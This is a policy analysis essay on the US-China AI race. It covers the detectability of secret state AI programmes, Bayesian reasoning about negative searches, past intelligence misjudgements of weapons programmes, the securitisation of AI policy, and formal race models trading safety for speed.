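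A state could hide a programme **inside a known company** without building a secret site. Beijing could tell a company such as Alibaba to reserve part of an existing data centre for a state project. The company already has the chips, power supply and researchers, and a public reason to use them, so the data centre would look the same from outside. Even in the United States, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that a perfect analysis of a data centre may still leave it "in the dark about who uses it". Metering power use would not help much either, because it would show training at a company that trains models anyway.

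China's intelligence law would make it hard for the company to refuse, but the project would leave it with fewer chips for its own models. Its engineers would know that something was going on, and they talk to people at other companies and sometimes move to them. A project that took 5% of a company's computing power could probably escape notice, but one that took half would lead to late products and unhappy customers, which outsiders could see.

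### How much should finding nothing count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. Let *p* be the probability that a programme exists before anyone searches, and *d* the probability that a search would find it if it did. Assume also that there are no false alarms, meaning that the search never reports a programme that isn't there. If the search finds nothing, the new probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

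As an illustration with unmeasured numbers, a 20% probability of a secret programme means that 20 of 100 possible worlds contain one. A search with an 80% chance of detection finds 16 of the 20 programmes. The other four are among the 84 worlds where the search finds nothing, so finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. A search with a 30% chance of detection misses 14 programmes, so finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 15% (14 of 94). A search that finds nothing should therefore change people's minds much more if it was likely to detect a programme.

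Searching again helps only if the new search could succeed where the old one failed. If three independent searches, each with a 30% chance of detecting a secret programme, all found nothing, the probability that one exists would fall to about 8%. But if all three rely on satellite images and the programme is inside a steelworks, the second and third searches add almost no information. This is a good reason to combine satellite images with chip records and human sources.

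The size of the programme matters even more. Suppose the original 20% consists of a 10% chance of a large programme and a 10% chance of a small one, and that a search would find the large one 80% of the time and the small one 10% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a large programme falls to about 2%, while the probability of a small one falls only to 9.9%. For a newly built site with 100,000 chips, a detection rate above one half seems reasonable, since construction takes about two years and leaves several kinds of evidence. For a few thousand chips in an existing building, even 10% may be too high. The lack of evidence so far therefore counts against a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI much more than against a modest secret laboratory.

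The public also hears only part of what intelligence agencies find. If the agencies had an 80% chance of finding a programme but would announce it only half the time, the public would have a 40% chance of hearing about it. Hearing nothing would then lower the public's estimate of the probability that a programme exists from 20% to 13%, while an official who knew that the agencies had found nothing could lower theirs to 5%. The public and the official could therefore reasonably disagree.

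The false-alarm rate matters most when a search appears to find something. Suppose a search has an 80% chance of detecting a programme that exists and a 10% chance of raising an alarm when none does. An alarm would then raise the probability that a programme exists from 20% to only 67%, so one alarm in three would be false. Large guarded building sites are common enough in both countries that a less careful analyst could easily raise false alarms more often.

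People who start with different estimates of whether a secret programme exists will still disagree after a search finds nothing. If the search had an 80% chance of detecting a programme if one existed, someone who started at 50% should now put the probability at about 17%, and someone who started at 5% should put it at about 1%. Choosing a starting estimate requires other evidence, including how often rival states have run secret programmes in the past.

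## How well have states judged each other's secret weapons programmes?

States have often judged each other's secret weapons programmes badly, both overestimating and underestimating them. The United States and its allies raced against a German atomic bomb when Germany had only a small research project, forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles that were never built, and invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. They also missed most of the largest biological weapons programme in history and an Iraqi nuclear project with about 27,000 staff. These cases can't show how often intelligence agencies are wrong, because failures attract more study than correct estimates. But they show how the mistakes happen, and some of the same mistakes could be made about AI programmes.

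### The German bomb and the missile gap

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the atomic bomb, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) recounts in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about German work. He was mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival will think as you do. The Germans did know much the same science, but at about the time the Americans moved from research to production, Germany decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that it could not spare. It wrongly expected the Americans to share this judgement, and thought they were very unlikely to succeed either.

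By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany's nuclear project was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not satisfied. He wrote that reports of German uranium supplies and early scientific interest "must be explained away" before the Americans could safely disregard the threat, a standard that hardly any evidence could have met while Germany was still fighting.

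In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies, captured German research papers in Strasbourg that proved there was no race with Germany to build the bomb. The first US nuclear test was still eight months away. Wellerstein names only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, who left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos once this was clear. The others finished the bomb, and the United States used it against Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

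The next imaginary race began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The table shows how American estimates of the Soviet missile force changed. The figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and from two declassified intelligence estimates published by the State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

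| Date of estimate | Period covered | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| October 1963 | All first-generation deployment, in retrospect | 4 |

American analysts could follow Soviet missile tests closely, but they knew almost nothing about production. In a briefing note of February 1961, reprinted in the CIA history, Sherman Kent wrote that the evidence on numbers was so poor that analysts "would prefer to pass over it completely", but that the threat was too serious for them to refuse to give a figure. So they estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and, given how valuable the missiles would be to it, predicted that it would build a great many. But the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and analysts later concluded that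 Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to wait for a better one.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union had built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The Americans had estimated the size of this force about right, but in 1963 they still admitted "difficulty in understanding the Soviet rationale" for it. Mirror-imaging may explain this, since American planners expected a superpower to care most about threatening the other superpower.

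Institutional interest made the estimates worse. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird, reports that in 1960 the US Air Force predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted about 50. The Air Force stood to gain the most money from a missile race. But even the lower figure was more than ten times too high, so the Air Force's interest explains the gap between the estimates better than it explains the error they shared.

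The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had begun mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA officials had accepted this as fact. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than that "Americans believed in our power". The bluff backfired. After the 1957 tests the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted in 1967 that the Soviet Union had had few ICBMs in 1961. He said the United States had built up its own missiles anyway because it could not be sure what the Soviet Union would do with its capacity to make more (summarised by Weapons and Warfare).

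Satellites largely settled the dispute. The first successful flight of the Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Until then, analysts had seen so little of the country that they sensibly refused to treat a lack of evidence for missile sites as evidence that there were none. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. If the Soviet Union had built 140 launchers in groups of eight, the size analysts assumed for new sites, there would have been about 18 complexes, and the photographs should have shown about nine. Analysts had found five confirmed or possible ones, not all of them finished. That year Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Air Force still disagreed, and put the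 Soviet force at about 50.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons while preparing to expand its own programme enormously. Much of the new work took place under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation that eventually had about 50 sites and tens of thousands of staff. American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The Federation of American Scientists summarised their book in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

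The best clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 American analysts traced the outbreak to a military laboratory and concluded that it very probably still had an active weapons programme. According to the State Department's published copy of the *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, the department dissented, accepting that biological weapons stocks had been involved but not that the evidence showed current production.

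Outside experts also disagreed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, thought the reported illnesses did not fit the American account well. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, add that Washington had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that investigators could not substantiate. That episode probably made Meselson more sceptical of the anthrax accusation, which turned out to be true.

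In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Soviet leaders debated what to admit and decided to keep lying. In August 1990 the foreign minister's script for a meeting with his American counterpart included the words "We have no biological weapons", according to documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk and changed his mind. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Even the American officials who had made the accusations in the 1980s had underestimated the programme.

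Soviet officials had misjudged the United States too. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but they apparently did not believe he had. American agents had contributed to this distrust in the late 1960s through a deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". The false belief may have encouraged the Soviet programme, but it was not the only motive. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how scientists used the promise of new weapons to win support for genetic engineering. The files on the original Soviet decision are still secret.

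### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

Britain's official Iraq Inquiry found that, before the 1991 Gulf War, British intelligence assumed Iraq was trying to enrich uranium only with centrifuges. Most other experts also expected centrifuges. Analysts were looking for the method they would have chosen themselves. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had explored four methods and had made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, an energy-intensive technique that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then largely abandoned.

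They had also missed the scale of the work. Just before the war, the American list of bombing targets included two Iraqi nuclear sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The truth emerged because Iraq lost the war and had to let in inspectors, who eventually found more than twenty sites. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the project had cost $5 billion to $10 billion over a decade and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Without the war, Iraq could have built its first bomb by 1993, two years earlier than British analysts had thought.

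After this shock, British analysts tended to judge Iraq's capabilities on a "worst case" basis, according to the Iraq Inquiry. American analysts also carried forward assumptions from 1991. By 2003 both governments believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the US government also believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the United States and Britain invaded in March, the Iraq Survey Group, which the US government created that May, found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The presidential WMD Commission concluded that American intelligence had got almost nothing right except that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

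The CIA's 2006 review, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive obtained, attributed this mainly to Iraq's long history of lying, which led analysts to spend too little time asking whether it had stopped. By the end of 1995 most of what Iraq was saying was true, but analysts mistook even its attempts to comply for concealment. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented an intercepted order from one Iraqi officer to another to "remove" references to nerve agents as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, the order was part of Iraq's effort to cooperate with inspectors.

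The Carnegie Endowment (2004) disagreed about when the mistake began, finding that unclassified American assessments of Iraq's weapons had been fairly reasonable until October 2002. Early that year, the agencies agreed that they had no direct evidence of remaining chemical or biological weapons, though they thought some might be left. If this is right, the worst error came when Washington was already preparing for war, and long-standing assumptions cannot fully explain it.

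The two Iraqi cases show why always assuming the worst is a poor way to avoid surprise. It makes a state less likely to underestimate a rival's weapons programme, as in 1991, but more likely to overestimate one, as in 2003. Michael Kuiken's rule that Washington should always expect China to surprise it carries the same risk.

### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

Advanced AI is usually compared to nuclear weapons, and researchers have often criticised the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it and listed the main objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the work, software is hard to detect, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz still thinks nuclear history can provide useful warnings, because the two technologies don't have to be closely alike for a warning to apply.

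Outsiders can test Chinese AI, which is the strongest reason to doubt the comparison with secret weapons programmes. Anyone with enough chips can download and run the best models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, whereas American analysts in 1960 had no way to examine a Soviet missile. The 1960 forecast of Soviet missile numbers was at least 35 times too high. Testing would expose an error of that size about China's public models within a week.

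China's released models show only the minimum it can do. It may also have secret programmes, as the Soviet Union did when it hid biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. But the Soviet Union could divert many of its best biologists into secret work because it had no successful biotechnology companies to lose. Diverting China's best AI engineers would do more damage to its companies, and the damage would be easier to see.

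Competing companies also have reasons to exaggerate their own progress or their rivals'. A Chinese founder who tells investors that AGI is near has much the same motive as Khrushchev had, and American developers, like the Air Force in 1960, can benefit when Washington fears a foreign rival. Such claims are weak evidence until somebody checks them.

Intentions are harder to judge in AI than they were with missiles. A missile site has one purpose, so analysts could learn a great deal from photographs of a few sites. Chips, data centres and engineers serve ordinary customers as well as armies, and China would want plenty of all three even if its leaders had no interest in AGI. Analysts could therefore easily repeat the mistake of 1957 and infer that a programme exists because a country is able to run one. They could also repeat their mistake about Iraq's centrifuges by looking only for an American-style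 project built around huge language models, when some state-backed Chinese scientists prefer other approaches.

The historical errors also took years to correct. The Americans took more than two years to learn that Germany was not building a bomb and almost four to abandon their belief in a missile gap. Iraq hid most of its nuclear work for about a decade, and the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological programme for about 17 years. In AI, a lead of four to nine months could disappear or pass to the other side long before such an error was discovered.

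## How did AI competition come to be treated as a question of national survival?

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Company leaders, commissions and politicians have since gone further and claimed that the nation's survival is at stake. Most policymakers in Washington accept that there is a race, but their policies suggest they are much less sure that survival depends on it.

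### Securitisation theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when people agree to treat it as one, not because of its nature. They called this process securitisation. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a general, declares a threat to the existence of something valuable, often the state but sometimes an economy, a culture or a species. If an audience whose support the speaker needs, such as a parliament or the voters, accepts this claim, the speaker can justify measures that the audience would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on trade.

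The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, since a government can securitise an imagined invasion as well as one that is coming. But Buzan and his colleagues generally wanted to keep issues in ordinary politics, because in an emergency people stop asking what a measure costs and whether it works.

### How the theory fits American AI policy

Companies were among the first to present AI competition as a question of national survival. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* places it in a longer history. Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese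 project existed. Seven years after Altman's warning, the US-China Commission called for an American Manhattan Project.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

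These speakers disagree about what is under threat. Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this idea to AI safety research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about a "decisive strategic advantage" without applying it to rivalry between great powers. In 2021 and 2022, people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry mainly about China. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the idea of a decisive advantage spread through Washington.

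Under Trump, officials more often say that American leadership is under threat. In January 2025 the White House justified scrapping President Biden's AI order by saying that its requirements would "threaten American technological leadership" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Two months later OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". A country can lose a lead and survive, as the United States has in 5G equipment. But a lead is unusually easy to declare under threat, because any progress by a rival, however peaceful, endangers it.

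Both parties in Congress have largely accepted that the United States is in an AI race with China. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, warned in June 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules for AI. In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". But Congress has not accepted every policy justified this way. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

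Some of the measures that followed are exceptional. The export controls of October 2022 apply to foreign companies that never agreed to them, and the CIA now shares secret intelligence with AI developers. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models despite objections from Nvidia and other technology companies. That October, the government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

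Yet the Trump administration has also advanced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). A government that thought those chips would decide the nation's survival would be unlikely to sell them for a share of the revenue. Some of Trump's advisers do not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan has called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction", and David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. That definition makes the race a competition for customers, in which a country that loses can try again.

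### What official documents contain

Speeches and advertisements are designed to alarm, so laws and orders may better show how governments actually treat AI. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's AI order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

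Guo and Zhang moved a window 15 words wide through the texts and linked terms that appeared in the same window more often than chance would predict. They measured the strength of each link with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together only as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also calculated what share of the other terms each term was linked to, and which terms had the best-connected neighbours.

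| | Term with the most links (share of other terms) | Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Terms most closely tied to "safety" (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk (0.367) | Conformity assessment, notified body | Health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| United States | Risk (0.388) | Education, employment, finance | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
| China | *Anquan*, meaning both safety and security (0.286) | Generated content, labelling | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

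National survival, China and the armed forces do not appear in the American results. The American documents describe AI mostly as a source of ordinary risks in schools, workplaces and banks. This suggests that the language of survival was not yet used in the rules for everyday uses of AI, though it could still have shaped export controls and defence budgets, which documents of this kind barely cover. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American documents partly reflect a policy that has since ended.

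The American result for "safety" also rests on little evidence. Its strongest link is to "robustness", which appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts. Because the windows overlap, a single use of a word falls within 15 of them, so the link seems to rest on one use of "robustness". The European link to "health" has much more support, since "health" appears in 975 windows.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the European, American and Chinese governments regulate different things under the name of safe AI. European officials mean a certified product, American officials a reliable system, and Chinese officials a service that does not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang add that this undermines explanations based on rivalry, because the governments are not competing over a single asset. That claim goes too far, because two governments can define safety differently and still want the same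 chips.

### Security politics inside China

China's leaders also present AI as a security matter, though mainly to audiences at home. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government did so to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the survival of the regime made those audiences receptive, and tension with other great powers made them more so. Zeng thought the strategy could backfire by turning China inward and damaging its AI industry. In a later book he concluded that economic priorities mattered more than security in Chinese AI policy, and that the policy was not a unified plan from the top. Forsyth, in *Book Review*, found the claim of disunity less convincing.

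In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng describes two fears that ChatGPT raised in China, of falling behind the United States and of losing control over what people read and believe. Beijing responded with rules in July 2023 that require developers of generative AI to register algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Abiri notes that the regulators dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and argues that China sacrifices regulation for speed much as America does. He also writes that Party leaders frame AI as a contest for national survival, but the speeches he quotes don't support this. Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" and spoke of occupying the high ground, which refers to leadership in AI rather than national survival.

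When Chinese officials talk about survival, they usually mean the regime's survival. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major risks from AI. The first was that it was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, though he did not allege anyone had used them against China.

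Security concerns have therefore led the two countries to nearly opposite conclusions about regulating AI. China's concern that what chatbots write could threaten the regime leads naturally to controlling chatbots, while the US concern about losing its technological lead makes rules that slow developers look dangerous.

Beijing accuses Washington of securitisation in language close to that of securitisation theorists. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), published in September, the commerce ministry complained that the United States "politicizes distillation", which the ministry regards as a normal commercial practice. When Washington barred civilian agencies from using Chinese AI in October, the ministry called the ban "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese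 AI companies* (2026). Mao Ning of the foreign ministry objected to the CIA's briefings on 9 December, saying that American intelligence agencies had "mischaracterized competition as a security issue", according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026).

She has a point about distillation, since a company whose model is copied first loses customers. The American journalist Alex Shultz made the same point in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). But Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of American models, so the practice isn't purely commercial. The Chinese government is also in a weak position to complain that others define national security too broadly, since its own security minister lists chatbots among the threats to its political system.

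### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Governments usually invoke emergencies to impose rules, but in AI, American politicians and companies have more often invoked an emergency to remove rules or avoid making them. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race.

Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In their submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI argued that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The website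 warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor vetoed the bill.

Such statements show what people argued, but the events of May 2026 are better evidence of what changed minds. Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign an order on testing frontier models. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump said, "We're leading China," and explained that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". His motive was mixed, though, because Fortune (2026) reported that technology figures had lobbied him not to sign. He signed a version of the order on 2 June.

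Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that national security should come first, and asks whether deregulation would improve it. It would do so only if regulation substantially slows developers, the extra speed from removing it produces a lasting lead, and that lead is worth more than the protection a country gives up by deregulating.

On the first assumption, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Percentages like these are a poor measure, but a lag of four to nine months is also small. A critique in Lawfare adds that knowledge about AI leaks quickly, so racing ahead often helps competitors catch up. But a short lead can also persuade people that every week counts. The main question is whether a lead of a few months could ever be decisive. If it could not, it is not worth giving up oversight to gain one.

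The evidence on the second assumption is less direct. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation, but much of the research concerns environmental regulation, which affects industries such as carmaking, where companies rarely compete over a few months. By a rough calculation, delaying each model by 30 days would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the present American lead if all development stopped during the delay. But a company can work on its next model while inspectors test the last one, so research should lose much less time than that, though the company would lose some sales. Heavier rules could set companies back further.

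On the third point, Abiri lists the dangers a country without oversight would face: hacking and AI-generated propaganda soon, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. Deregulation could speed up all of these, whichever country was ahead. This is his strongest argument, because an enemy does not need to lead the race to use a dangerous American model. The argument is weaker if China would build equally dangerous models anyway, because American rules would then protect Americans from only some of them.

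Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh instead disputes the factual premise that the US and China are racing for a decisive advantage. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that this story misdescribes China and could come true because people believe it. He and Kristy Loke wrote in *The Wire China* that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify racing. They also objected that American policymakers hear that China has little interest in regulating AI, when China has binding rules and has been preparing more.

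Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" fits claims about the Chinese government better than claims about Chinese companies. Beijing has set no deadline for AGI, but DeepSeek and Moonshot openly want to build it. There is some evidence, though only one anecdote, that talk of a race could help bring one about, as Ó hÉigeartaigh fears. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that Trump's new AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

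### Who gains from the framing?

Speakers have used the same rivalry to ask for very different policies, and each request would help the company that made it.

| Speaker | Claim | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, January 2025 | America must win the "AI War" | A five-point plan for winning, from a company that sells AI to the armed forces |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | American AI must prevail over "CCP-built" AI | Voluntary cooperation in place of state laws, looser copyright rules, faster building of data centres |
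| Anthropic, September 2025 | Selling chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country" | Tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors |
| AMD, September 2025 | American technology should spread around the world | Room to sell chips abroad, with controls on the most advanced |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser export controls |

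The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and its chief executive has said that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. Soon after publishing Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would profit from the construction he called for. None of this proves that the warnings brought in the money. Palantir, for example, was selling software to the armed forces long before anyone spoke of an AI race.

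Politicians also gain from invoking competition with China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. A senator who wants funding for research or a factory can win more votes for it by calling it a response to Beijing.

The critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, which wants governments to take AI safety more seriously. But the foundation has not funded only critics. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded CSET, whose former staff helped design the export controls, and gave $30 million to OpenAI.

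### A threat can be useful and real

A warning can be true even when the person giving it stands to profit. Arms manufacturers benefited from fear of Germany in the 1930s, and Germany did start a war. Some of the evidence for the threat also comes from people with no financial stake in it. A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets while secretly affiliated with two Chinese companies. Alvin Graylin disputes much of the race story in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* but still writes that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine", which is stronger evidence than another warning from a contractor.

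Defenders of the framing can also argue that it gets safety measures adopted. Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to make developers report on their most powerful models and share safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but security concerns later moved him some way in the same direction. His order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026) called this a drastic change in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. But the review is voluntary and officials cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The binding measures that Washington now justifies by national security fall mostly on Chinese chips and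 models, so the framing has so far done more to restrict China's AI than dangerous AI made in the US.

People who once promoted the race may also find it hard to call off. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google urged the Trump administration to keep America ahead. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that American developers slow down by no more than their lead over China, and the heads of OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused, citing competition with China, and that his allies dismissed the executives' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

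## What does fear of an unseen rival do to safety?

Fear of a rival gives a developer a reason to skimp on precautions, because precautions take time and the rival may not take them. Formal models of technology races share this result but differ on whether it helps to know the rival's progress. Whether a small chance of a secret programme justifies racing depends mostly on how bad losing would be compared with both sides racing.

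### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

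Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much ability matters. A weak team can overtake a much stronger one by dropping its precautions when µ is small, but usually not when µ is large.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

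| Teams, enmity and µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, µ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is total safety.

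A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. The strongest team still wins, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. The chance that every team is weak falls quickly as µ grows.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team stays back only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least as large as *s* − Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of at most

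s = Δ / e

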